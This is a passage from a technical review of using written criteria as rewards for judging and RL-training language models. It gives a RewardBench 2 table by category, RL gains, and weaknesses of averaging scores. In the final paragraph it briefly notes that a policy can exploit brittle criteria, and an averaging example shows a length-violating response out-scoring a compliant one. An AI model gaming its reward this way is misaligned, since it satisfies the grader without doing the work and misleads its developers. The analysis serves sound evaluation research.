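With α = 1, the criteria made a Qwen3.5 judge slightly more accurate overall than Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on *RewardBench 2*, but the pattern varied by category:

| Category | Judge alone | Judge with full method | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
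|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84.4 | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | 61.8 | 71.0 | 66.2 |
| Factuality | 76.8 | 79.5 | 84.6 |
| Focus | 77.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| Overall | 80.0 | 85.1 | 84.1 |

Written criteria work better than the trained reward model for mathematics and precise instructions, where developers can often state what a good answer requires. The trained reward model is better at judging factuality and focus. A team could therefore use written criteria for some prompts and a trained reward model for others.

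RL with this reward raised the average scores of four policies by 4.7 to 8.7 points on five benchmarks. These gains are relative to the same policies before RL, so they don't show whether the method trains a better policy than an ordinary reward model would.

Averaging the scores also gives less protection than the rule in *Nemotron-Cascade*. For example, a response that breaks a length limit but scores 0.9 on both the criteria and overall quality gets a reward of 0.60, while one that respects the limit but scores 0.4 on the criteria and 0.3 on overall quality gets 0.57.

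Written criteria don't require labelling prompts, but their quality depends on the model that writes them. If that model leaves out an important requirement, responses that meet it may score no higher than those that don't. The survey also warns that a policy can exploit brittle criteria. *C2* (2026) found that a reward model became less accurate when it used criteria it had written itself. Training with both helpful and misleading criteria brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 78.5% accuracy, about the same as using criteria from a model four times its size. Before using written criteria in RL, developers can measure the reward model's accuracy with and without them on a labelled sample of the RL prompts.
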